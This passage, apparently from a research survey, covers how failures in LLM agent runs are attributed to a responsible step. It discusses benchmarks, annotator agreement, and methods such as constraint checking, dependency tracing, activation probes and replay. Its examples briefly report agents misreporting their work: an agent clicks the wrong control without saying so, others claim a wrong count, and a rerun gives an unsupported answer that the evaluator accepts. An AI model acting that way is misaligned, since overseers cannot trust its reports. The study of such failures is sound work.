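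Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, use nearly the same definition for coding agents. A step is decisive if replacing it with some other step would lead to success. This definition is very broad on its own, since step 1 would always qualify if the agent could have written the complete correct patch there. Their annotation guideline narrows it by counting a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction. *DeFA* (2026), an automatic method, also has a language model judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. If several steps qualify, the model compares how directly each explains the failure and need not choose the earliest.

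Barke and colleagues instead label the first unrecoverable error, which they define as

*t\** = min { *t* : the error at *t* is in the causal chain, and the agent never recovered from it }.

This relies less on imagination, because annotators can see in the log whether the agent recovered. They still need a counterfactual to decide which errors belong in the causal chain. "Unrecoverable" is also ambiguous. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes at step 5 that a folder contains only duplicates, and deletes the folder at step 20. The agent never recovers from the error at step 5, so the annotation rule points to that step. But the paper's conclusion describes the target as the point "where recovery becomes impossible", which is step 20.

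The origin is the step where the error entered the run. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, define it as

*t\** = min { *t* : step *t* introduced an error that was relevant to the failure and still unrepaired at the end }.

A step doesn't count as the cause if it only carries out, passes on or reveals an existing error. If a manager agent gives a wrong instruction and a worker follows it, the cause is the instruction. If the worker departs from a sound instruction, the cause is the worker's step. If a checker misses the error, the cause is still the step that introduced it.

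This rule doesn't guarantee that correcting the origin would have saved the run. In one of their examples, a team of agents planned a trip with a budget of $1,200 and mistook nightly accommodation prices for two-night totals. The labelled step is 73, where an agent recorded one property at "$483 for 2 nights". That is a reasonable choice for where the misreading began, but correcting it alone would have left the plan unchanged, because the team chose another property, recorded at step 74 as "$317 for 2 nights". Correcting the price at step 74 might not have saved the run either. At the true price, the flights and lodging came to $1,230, which was over budget, but the benchmark's evaluator had already failed the plan on common-sense checks and never ran its budget test.

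Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, give up on naming one step and define a set of contributing steps:

A step is a cause of a failure if the agent's action at that step was wrong given the task and the earlier steps, the agent did not correct it later, and it contributed to the failure.

Yeh and colleagues drop the requirement that correcting one of these steps would make the run succeed, because complex tasks often fail through several errors together, and because annotators normally can't produce a perfect replacement action or rerun the agent from the corrected step. Their 88 failed runs have 1.56 contributing steps on average, and one has 12. Without the requirement, the definition is easier to apply, but annotators have to decide what "contributed" means.

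### Two errors that are each enough

The cause of a failure may be a set of steps rather than a single step. Suppose an agent has to email the quarter's sales total, after refunds, to the finance director. At step 4 it forgets to subtract the refunds. At step 9 it sends the email to someone else with a similar name, and the run ends. The task succeeds only if the right total reaches the right person, so correcting either step alone would not prevent the failure.

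If only step 4 is corrected, the right total goes to the wrong person, and if only step 9 is corrected, the director gets the wrong total. The task still fails in both cases because each error is sufficient for failure, which philosophers call overdetermination.

| Definition | Answer |
|---|---|
| Decisive step, if the agent's other actions stay the same | None, because no single correction leads to success |
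| Decisive step, if all later actions are made correct | Step 4 |
| First unrecoverable error | Step 4 |
| Origin | Step 4 |
| Contributing steps | Steps 4 and 9 |

A developer who is told only about step 4 will fix the refunds, but the next run will still fail. One remedy is to look for the smallest set of corrections that would make the run succeed, which here means correcting both step 4 and step 9.

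A failure can also have more than one decisive step. If one agent writes a bug and a second agent approves the code without testing it, correcting either step could save the run. Choosing the earliest decisive step always puts the blame on the first agent, even though the second should have caught the bug.

### How Who&When got its labels

The decisive-step definition comes with the Who&When collection, which has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems are less varied than that count suggests, because CaptainAgent assembled 126 of them, each for one question. Each of these produced one run of at most ten steps. The other 58 runs, some with about 130 steps, all come from Magentic-One. The questions are from GAIA and a similar set called AssistantBench.

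Three experts on AI agents divided up the logs. For each log, one expert named the responsible agent, the step and the reason, and flagged the label if unsure. The experts flagged between 15% and 30% of their labels, discussed those cases until they all agreed, and then checked each other's work. The process took about 84 hours. When they voted on each other's uncertain cases, they initially disagreed about 20% of the time, according to *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). That figure excludes labels the original annotator was sure about.

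The written guideline doesn't quite match the formula. Annotators must first choose an agent and then one of that agent's steps. If several agents made mistakes, annotators choose the agent whose mistake was most serious, whereas the formula selects the earliest decisive mistake. The guideline allows "some subjectivity" and requires annotators to name an agent even when none made an obvious mistake, which may help explain why runs that ended in a content-filter crash are still blamed on an agent.

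Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the GAIA runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the team had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In five, the fault lay between two agents. In one run, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

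### One run with two different labels

Barke and colleagues relabelled some of the same logs, and one of those logs shows how the rules differ. In it, a Magentic-One team needed information from a research paper available as a PDF. Who&When labels step 3 as the failure, on the grounds that the browsing agent could not reliably open the documents.

The browsing agent was still struggling at step 17, when it failed to download the PDF and search it as instructed. The coordinating agent noticed that the information was missing and handed the job to an agent that works with files. A copy of the paper reached the team's workspace, but at step 33 the file agent tried to open "path_to_july_2020_paper.pdf", which did not exist. The name looks like an unfilled placeholder. The team never read the paper, and Barke and colleagues label step 33 as the first unrecoverable error, under the category for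 invented information.

AgentRx presents this as a case where Who&When blamed an error that the team had recovered from. That seems correct, but step 3 could still be decisive by Who&When's definition. If the browsing agent had read the paper at step 3, the team would not have needed the file agent, and the run might well have succeeded. Correcting the file path at step 33 might also have saved it. If either correction would have worked, Who&When's formula picks step 3 because it came earlier, while AgentRx's rule excludes step 3 because the team found another route.

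Step 3 qualifies only if the browsing agent could open the PDF. If its tools couldn't do that, it had no correct action available, and *DeFA*'s feasibility condition would rule the step out. A developer would probably want to know about both problems, since fixing one requires a better browser tool and fixing the other requires a reliable way to pass file paths between agents.

### How often do annotators agree?

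Many agreement studies report Cohen's kappa, whose correction for chance works as follows:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each had assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. If they agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 20% by chance, kappa is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. When annotators choose among dozens of steps, chance agreement is small and kappa is close to *p*ₒ.

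*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two annotators. Its experts reached 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step. In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, report much lower agreement for their collection, MP-Bench. The studies asked for different things:

| Study | What annotators decided | Runs | Agreement before discussion |
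|---|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues: AgentRx | Failure category | 30 | Mean kappa 0.89 |
| Wang, Xie and Huo: RootSE | Earliest decisive step | 102 | Kappa 0.78 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Step where the failure originated | 220 | Alpha 0.64 |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues: LongRCA Bench | Origin | 294 | Same step in 40.3% of pairs |
| In and colleagues: MP-Bench | Every incorrect action | 289 | All three experts marked 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked |

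The AgentRx figure appears to cover only the category, and picking one of nine categories is easier than picking one of fifty steps. Some of the 30 runs also came from the incident-diagnosis system Flash, whose runs have a median of three steps, which left little room to disagree about the step.

Wang, Xie and Huo measured agreement on the step in RootSE, the collection that accompanies *TrajAudit*, but on runs chosen to have a clear answer. They began with 500 runs and removed 88 with ambiguous task descriptions and 48 whose tests checked unstated requirements. They then removed 262 because more than one test had failed, which might mean the agent made several independent errors. This last filter probably excludes many cases like the sales email.

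They also tested a sample of the labels. In 30 runs, the annotators corrected the labelled step without looking at the reference solution, and the agent continued from there. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the labelled steps mattered, but as Wang, Xie and Huo acknowledge, it doesn't prove that any of them was the only cause. Correcting a later step might also have worked.

LongRCA Bench has much longer runs, averaging 156 steps, and 22 computer science students labelled them. Where two students labelled the same run, they named the same responsible role in 66.1% of pairs but the same step in only 40.3% (up from 24.7% in an earlier calibration round on 100 runs). Few of the disagreements were close, and in 38.1% of all pairs the two steps were more than 20 apart. Students agreed on the exact step in 59.0% of pairs when they blamed the same role and 3.8% when they didn't.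 Two experts settled the disagreements, and the final review dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because their cause remained ambiguous. But most runs in the main round had only one annotator, so disagreements about them couldn't be detected.

Agreement looks lowest in MP-Bench, partly because of what the experts were asked to do. Three experts marked every action in each log as correct or incorrect, including repeats of the same error. Of the steps that at least one expert marked incorrect, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step incorrect, there was about a 48% chance that a given other expert had too. This calculation ignores the steps that nobody marked incorrect, which kappa would have counted as agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from uneven thoroughness, since an expert who marks the first of five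 identical errors and skips the rest creates four disagreements with one who marks them all. The experts also disagreed about strategy, such as whether the agents should have searched the web before writing code. The figures don't show how often the experts would have disagreed about a single decisive step.

Language models disagree as well. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 label 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, only two agreed on 346, and people reviewed the remaining 384. Unanimity among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all tend to blame the step with the most obvious error message.

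### Is a single label worth having?

In and colleagues argue that asking for one responsible step is a mistake, because several strategies can be reasonable for the same task and whether a step counts as an error depends on which strategy the analyst has in mind. A benchmark that accepts only one answer will therefore mark sensible diagnoses as wrong. They propose a ranking in which the steps that most experts marked come first. Ma and colleagues also call the single label ill-posed, because different repairs can each fix the same failed run.

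The reasons for a strict rule are mostly practical. A developer with a log full of errors needs somewhere to start, and the earliest error that the agent never repaired is more useful than a list of everything that went wrong. The rule also gives automatic methods a fixed target. Choosing between two real causes may be partly a matter of convention, but researchers can still compare methods if every annotator follows the same convention.

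A rule can settle which of two acknowledged errors to name, but annotators can still disagree about whether a step was an error or whether it affected the outcome. The LongRCA students all used the same definition, and their answers were still often more than 20 steps apart. MP-Bench is weak evidence against strict rules because its experts had no rule for choosing between errors. Another problem with its ranking is that experts may all notice a conspicuous symptom and overlook the less obvious error that caused it.

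It is more sensible to record every unrepaired error that plausibly contributed to the failure and mark one as the place to start. This adds little work, since annotators have to look for the other errors anyway before they can choose one. AgentRx already stores its labels in roughly this form, with an ordered list of failures for each run and the critical one marked. In the sales-email case, the developer would start with the missing refunds and still see that the address was wrong.

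## How accurately can the responsible step be found from the log alone?

Researchers usually score automatic methods by step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the exact step that annotators labelled. On the Who&When collection, the best of the original prompting methods scored 14.2% in 2025. By October 2026, strong models reached about 50% on short runs and 35% on long ones. A perfect score isn't realistic, because annotators often disagree about which step was responsible. On some benchmarks, a rule that doesn't use the log, such as always choosing the last step, also scores well, so a high score isn't always evidence that a method can diagnose a failure from the log.

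### Asking a language model directly

Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who built Who&When, tried three ways of asking a language model for the responsible step:

- Whole log at once: the model reads the entire log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and judges whether that step contains the decisive error. The search stops at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

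A model that reads a long log in one go can overlook the line that matters. A model that goes step by step has to judge each step before seeing its consequences, and it stops at the first step it flags, even if it flags that step wrongly. Binary search needs only seven or eight questions for a run of 130 steps, but one wrong answer at the start excludes the responsible step from the rest of the search. The 14.2% was the best result from these methods in 2025.

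Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* gives these results, from October 2026, for models that received only a prompt and the log:

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
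| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of each subset. If those sizes are right, Opus 4.8's lead on long runs is a single run, and Opus 5's true rate there could plausibly be anywhere between 21% and 54%. The study did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which may do better.

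Identifying the responsible agent is easier than identifying the step, especially in long runs. If that agent acts 40 times, a model can identify it correctly and still choose one of the 39 wrong steps.

Three other 2026 models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, did less well when *DeFA* compared the prompting methods on all 184 runs. Their step accuracy was 15% to 18% with the whole log at once, 22% to 27% with step-by-step prompting, and 31% to 38% with binary search. However, about 46% of the whole-log answers were within one step of the label. When the models missed by one step, they may have found the right event but miscounted, or blamed the message next to the labelled one.

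The same prompts scored 64% to 72% on a sample of 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer collection in which researchers insert the errors themselves, so the location of each error is certain. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. An inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes on its own, and the scoring is a little more lenient because some of these runs have several acceptable answers.

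### Checking the log against explicit constraints

AgentRx, the program by Barke and colleagues, gathers evidence before asking a model for its verdict. It works in five stages:

1. An adapter converts the log to a common format, so the same program can read logs from different agent systems.
2. A language model writes constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tool schemas (the descriptions of each tool's inputs and outputs) and the domain's policy, if it has one, and hold for the whole run. Others come from the task and from what has happened so far, and the model writes new ones at each step.
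3. Each constraint has a guard and an assertion. The guard determines whether the constraint applies at a given step. If it does, the program tests the assertion, using code for structured data and a language model for anything that needs interpretation.
4. The program records each violation along with the step number and the evidence.
5. A language model acting as judge reads the run, the violations and the checklist of failure categories. It names the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, and gives that step a category. It can overrule a violation that the context explains.

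In one τ-bench run, the agent looks up a product and reports "11 available T-shirt options". AgentRx generates a constraint, TSHIRT_COUNT_MATCHES, that counts the options in the tool's response and compares the total with the agent's claim. Its guard presumably limits the check to steps where the agent reports such a count. The numbers don't match, so the judge receives the violation and the part of the log that contradicts the claim. By the definitions used here, this is an observation error, because the correct count was in the agent's input.

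Barke and colleagues compared AgentRx with a plain judge that saw the run and the category definitions but none of the violations. Both used GPT-5. The table gives step accuracy and then category accuracy, averaged over three attempts:

| Source of runs | Plain judge | AgentRx with violations and checklist | Best variant for each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 29.9% / 30.8% | 39.3% / 47.0% | 42.7% / 47.0% |
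| Flash | 80.2% / 58.7% | 80.2% / 59.5% | 82.5% / 65.9% |
| Magentic-One | 32.6% / 35.6% | 35.6% / 42.4% | 36.4% / 46.2% |
| Mixed sample | 51.9% / 46.7% | 61.5% / 59.3% | 61.5% / 59.3% |

The last column slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers picked the best variant using the same runs. On Flash, the variant with the best step accuracy used only the checklist, not violations. With one fixed configuration, the average gain over the plain judge is about 5.5 points for the step and 9 for the category. The paper's headline figure, a 75% average improvement in finding the step, is a relative gain over an adapted Who&When prompt. The gains also depend on the model. With OpenAI's o3 as judge, the same configuration gained only five points on the τ-bench steps and did slightly worse than the plain judge on Magentic-One.

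The violations helped the judge most in recognising wrong plans. In the τ-bench runs whose true category was intent-plan misalignment, the judge chose that category 6% of the time with only the checklist and 61% of the time when it also had the violations. These percentages are rough because they come from only six runs, each judged three times. Without the violations, the judge used "adherence failure", meaning a departure from a correct plan, as a catch-all, so a tally of its labels would have shown agents departing from good plans when their plans were bad. Neither version of the judge ever recognised an under-specified request, the most common category in the τ-bench runs.

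The violations can also mislead the judge. In one Flash run, a database query failed because the endpoint was down, which is a system failure. But most of the recorded violations concerned how the agent had chosen its query and its cluster of servers, so they pointed to an invalid call. In other runs the violation is real but comes after the cause, as in the run with the missing PDF, where AgentRx attributed the failure to a much later content-filter block. An optional stage asks a model to remove dubious constraints before the judge sees them.

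The extra evidence costs money too. At the prices Barke and colleagues assumed, the plain judge costs 5 cents per run, and a cheaper version of AgentRx that writes all its constraints at once costs 18 cents.

### Tracing how steps depend on each other

The consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. A plausible but wrong tool argument can cause several failed calls, and a judge that considers each step separately may blame one of those calls. Several methods therefore try to identify which earlier steps each later step relied on.

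*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first gives a language model the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, and has it describe how the task should go before it sees any intermediate steps. This is a sensible precaution, because an agent that has made an early mistake may reason coherently from then on and persuade a reader that nothing is wrong.

The model next summarises the run in short windows and picks out suspicious steps. It then labels how pairs of these steps are related, such as whether the later one builds on the earlier one, repeats it, corrects it, or introduces a new error. The program uses these labels to discard steps whose effects never reached the final answer. For each of the three strongest remaining candidates, the model considers whether correcting the step would have made the run succeed. Finally, it argues for and against its choice and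 each step within two places of it, to counter the tendency to defend the first plausible answer.

FALAT's best step accuracy on Who&When was 46.0% on short runs (with MiniMax 2.5) and 29.1% on long ones (with DeepSeek V3.2). In tests with GPT-5.4 Mini on short runs, removing the dependency labels lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while removing the layered summaries lowered it by 10.3.

Rafi and colleagues argue that stronger models alone are not enough to find the responsible step reliably. In their comparison, the best directly prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached only 38.8% accuracy on short runs and 18.9% on long ones. Newer results weaken this argument, because GPT-5.6 Terra beat both of FALAT's best scores with a plain prompt, though probably on fewer runs. FALAT might also improve a stronger model, but only a comparison using the same model would show whether it does.

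*DeFA* also maps dependencies, but for every step instead of only the suspicious ones. It uses rules to link tool requests to their results and delegated tasks to their execution. A language model adds links where a later step uses an earlier value or conclusion. The method then looks for steps that may have violated the task's requirements and traces where each problem came from and what it affected.

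In one Who&When run, a team of agents has to count the films that two rankings have in common. The browsing agent retrieves a table at step 12, another agent compares the rankings at step 16, and the team outputs "five" at step 19. The correct answer is six. The table puts *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the agent at step 16 counts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and leaves out *Demon Slayer*. *DeFA* links steps 12, 16 and 19, so its judge can compare the table with how the agent used it. The judge identifies step 16 as the responsible step, as the human annotators did. A judge that looked only at the final answer could not tell that the retrieved table was correct.

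Step accuracy on all 184 runs was between 48.9% and 52.7%, depending on the model, which is 8 to 10 points above the strongest competing method. There is good evidence that the links help, since accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when the final judge saw the same candidate steps without them. The method did worse on long runs, finding the labelled step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. In 17% of all runs, the labelled step never reached the final shortlist, so the judge could not choose it.

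### Reading a model's internal activations

When a language model reads a log, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. *A Mechanistic Study* tests whether these contain information about the responsible step that the model leaves out of its answer. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the activations at the end of each step. The probe computes

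*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the list of activations after rescaling, and *w* and *b* are learned from labelled runs. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

With the open model Qwen 7B, the best prompting method found the responsible step in 14.3% of short runs and 7.1% of long ones. A probe on the same model's activations reached 47.6% and 28.6%. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap and tried to close it with a technique called grafting.

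Grafting uses attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. Some heads tend to focus on the failing step when the model is about to answer, while others strongly influence the answer. At that point, grafting takes a vote among up to five of the heads that focus on the failing step and pushes the influential heads towards the winning step. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on short runs and 10.7% on long ones. The much smaller Qwen 0.5B did better, with 38.1% and 28.6%.

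The probe's scores may overstate how much information about the error the model's activations contain. The probe was trained on labelled runs from the same collection, so it may have learned where the labels tend to fall as well as what an error looks like. The researchers tested probes at two places in every layer of the model, and if they chose the best place using the test runs, the scores are somewhat too high. The gap between probes and written answers appeared only in models with at most 7 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored higher with written answers than any of the probes did.

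*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAP, a method that doesn't train on step labels. It assumes that most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, learns the typical patterns in their activations, and gives high scores to steps that fit these patterns poorly. It then uses the model's attention to pass some of each step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on. With Qwen3.5-9B, its accuracy was 47.6% on short Who&When runs and 34.5% on long ones, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best rival using the same model. The researchers did use labels on a fifth of the runs to choose the method's settings.

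*ReCast* trains a separate network on a model's activations, using 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones. Language models labelled most of the failed runs. On Who&When, *ReCast* beat the strongest competing method by 5.7 points on short runs and 9.2 on long ones.

### Fuller logs and runs with several errors

Some of the difficulty comes from the logs, because Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. TraceElephant, the collection that accompanies *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, provides complete traces, and *A Mechanistic Study* cites it as evidence that such traces can substantially improve attribution. Attribution is still hard with complete traces. In tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, GPT-4o reading the whole log at once found the right step in 16.3% of TraceElephant's CaptainAgent runs and 5.8% of its Magentic-One runs. SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B found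 it in 35.7% and 23.2%.

Results on TRAIL, Patronus AI's collection of annotated traces, are worse. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) gave GPT-4o the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 traces. GPT-4o came within two steps of the labelled error in 18% of the traces but never named the exact step. Always naming the middle step would have been right in 10% of the question-answering traces and 3% of the software ones. GPT-4o is an old model. The task was also partly ill-defined, because 81% of the traces contained more than one marked error and the test accepted only one.

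### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif's main objection is that a method can score well without reading the log. They collected failed runs of Llama models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. A rule that always named the last step was right for 67% of the 70-billion-parameter model's airline failures, and for 88% of the 8-billion-parameter model's airline failures and 96% of its retail failures. GPT-4o, which read the runs, did worse than the rule on all three sets.

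The rule works because of how these agents fail and how the researchers assigned the labels. Typically the agent gives up and transfers the customer to a human before doing any damage. No single action made the task impossible, so by convention the researchers label the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end. The rule also can't be wrong when a run has only one step, as was the case for 14 of the smaller model's 34 airline failures.

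In a larger set of 596 failures, the researchers checked by replay whether the correct actions could still have completed the task at each point. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained a step after which they could not. Among 38 failures from the original set that did contain such a step, the best position-based rule scored 44.2%, almost the same as random guessing at 42.5%. (Random guessing scores this well because the runs are so short.)

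The judges' low scores come partly from using a different definition of "decisive" than the labels do. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause, while the label marked the step where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the convention to another judge, Mistral Small, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller model's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the larger model's, but it still did worse than the last-step rule.

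The labels can still be right, because handing over a task the agent could have finished is a real error, and arguably a planning error. But a developer learns very little from a method that only reports that the agent stopped at the end.

Their proposed correction is to report how much a method gains over the best rule based on position alone:

*L* = Acc(*f*) − *A*ₚₒₛ.

Acc(*f*) is the step accuracy of method *f*, and *A*ₚₒₛ is the accuracy of the best of three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. The best rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, so that it isn't chosen because it happens to fit the test runs. The score is then averaged over many random splits. A method gets credit only if a statistical test shows that its gain is unlikely to be due to chance, with an adjustment when many methods are tested together. The calculation needs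 only the method's predictions and the labelled positions that a benchmark already publishes.

Several published systems still show skill on Who&When after this correction. The best simple rule scores 15.9% on short runs (always choosing the first step) and 12.1% on long ones (always choosing the last). On short runs, RAFFLES, a reasoning-based method, scores 51.6%. AgenTracer, a model trained for attribution, scores 42.9% when given the task's correct answer and 37.3% without it, and CORRECT scores 38.1%. All these scores clearly beat the rule. On long runs, only RAFFLES (27.6%) and CHIEF (29.3%), which builds a graph of causes from the log, clearly beat it. The original Who&When methods don't clearly beat the rule on either subset, and their best result on long runs, 8.6%, is below it.

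Always naming the same step is a somewhat cleverer rule, and it gives a higher baseline. The second step is the right answer in 26.0% of short runs, and the ninth is right in 13.4% of long ones. The table compares this rule with other results on Who&When. The studies used different models and test runs, so small differences between the methods mean little.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
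| Always the second step (short) or the ninth (long) | 26.0% | 13.4% |
| Best original prompting method, 2025 | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| Rafi and colleagues: FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues: SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Probe on Qwen 7B | 47.6% | 28.6% |

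The 2025 figure for short runs is higher than the 14.2% quoted earlier because it comes from an easier test, in which the model also received the correct answer to the task. It is still slightly lower than the score of a rule that picks a step without reading the log. The newer methods score well above that rule, and for Opus 5 and Terra the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few test runs.

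Across all 184 runs, the fixed-step rule would be right about 22% of the time. The three models in *DeFA*'s comparison scored below that, at 15% to 18%, when they read the whole log at once, and 22% to 27% when they read it step by step. *DeFA* itself scored around 50%, far above the rule.

The 67% to 96% figures therefore describe one set of benchmarks and don't show that automatic attribution is worthless. Naagarajan and Streif make the same point, and they tested whether their correction can detect real skill. The test used maths solutions with a labelled first mistake, where a step's position is only a weak clue to where the mistake is. Two ordinary language models clearly beat the positional rules on it.

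They recommend that benchmarks report how many of their failures have a decisive step that replay can verify. That share varies widely. For GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench, it was 63% in retail tasks and 87% in telecom tasks. For a coding agent on a set of software-repair tasks, it was 7.6% when the researchers applied the reference patch at each point and reran the tests, but 52.4% when they checked only whether the patch would still apply.

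## What does re-running the agent from a suspected step show?

Replay tests whether a run would have succeeded without a suspicious step, which a reader can't tell from the log alone. Researchers return the environment to its state just before the step, change the agent's action and let the agent continue. If it succeeds more often with the change than without it, the run could still be repaired at that step. This doesn't show that the failure began there or whether the agent's plan was at fault.

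### The procedure and its control

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score how well language models diagnose failed runs. Their program works as follows:

1. It resets the environment and repeats the agent's recorded actions up to the chosen step, checking that every observation exactly matches the original.
2. It runs a replacement action at that step and adds the result to the agent's context.
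3. The same agent continues on its own until it finishes or runs out of steps. The program does this five times, because the agent may choose differently each time.
4. As a control, it repeats the whole procedure with the agent's original action in place of the replacement.

The control is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems and restarted each task from the beginning, up to three times, with no guidance. The restarts succeeded for 6.9% of the failed runs. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

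A rerun can reach the right answer with the original fault still present. One of these tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never obtained the weather records. In one rerun they answered 30% and said they were relying on general historical patterns, and the evaluator accepted the answer.

ReplayRCA's score subtracts this kind of luck:

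score = mean success after the replacement − mean success after the original action.

If four of five continuations succeed after the replacement and one of five succeeds after the original action, the score is 80% − 20%, or +60 percentage points.

These numbers come from a real case. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the automatic check found that its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Different models proposed different corrections:

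| Model and proposed correction | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro: send a different email at step 43 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Grok 4.7: send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1: look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

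Gemini's correction made things worse, probably because the original refund had been right. The check had complained only about the email.

A score for one failure is very noisy. If the original action and its replacement are equally good and five of the ten continuations succeed, at least four of those successes will still come from the replacement about 10% of the time. Averages over many failures are more reliable.

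### How well do models repair failures?

Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which agents pay compensation, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final state, including whether refunds are correct to the cent. They used small models as the agents and kept only repeatable failures. A failure counted as repeatable if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and if at most one of five continuations succeeded when they replayed its first irreversible action unchanged.

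This left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. Thirteen models read the log of each run and were told that it had failed, but not why. For each log, each model proposed one step to change and one replacement action. The program removed or shortened any free text in the replacement, so it couldn't carry advice to the agent.

Grok 4.7 had the best score, at +51.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking doesn't establish which model diagnoses best. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and the smallest of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised its setting.

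In the control runs, the program replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, and 27.7% of continuations succeeded without any correction. A raw success rate would therefore have overstated how much the diagnosing model helped.

Always naming the last step closely matches the labels on some benchmarks, but it does much less well here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to intervene at the last one, a loss of 17.1 points. Some gain from intervening at the last step is expected, since some of these runs failed only because one action was missing at the end.

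Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, and their other results support this. Where the check found at least three kinds of problem, the average score was +13.4, compared with +73.5 where an email and a refund were missing.

The model that agrees most with others about where a run went wrong is also not always the best at repairing it. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models favoured (in 87% of failures) but ranked eighth on repairs. In a second test, models supervised runs as they happened, and those that were good at diagnosing finished failures were not always good at supervising.

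These results come from one simulated workplace, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The researchers also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, but 210 attempts produced none that were repeatable enough to use. It is therefore unknown whether stronger agents' failures are easier or harder to repair.

### Testing proposed causes

*DoVer*, which Ma and colleagues published in December 2025, tests a suspected cause of failure by editing the instructions that agents receive. It splits the log wherever the agents made a new plan, and a language model proposes a cause for each part. DoVer then changes the coordinating agent's plan, or its message to another agent, and re-runs the task from that point three times.

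Ma and colleagues call a proposed cause validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed, they ask whether the agents carried out the edited instruction and made progress towards the solution. Their tests on web and research tasks covered 234 proposed causes:

| Verdict | Meaning | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two runs succeeded | 49 |
| Partially validated | At least two runs followed the edit and made clear progress | 16 |
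| Refuted | At least two runs followed the edit without clear progress | 46 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | 123 |

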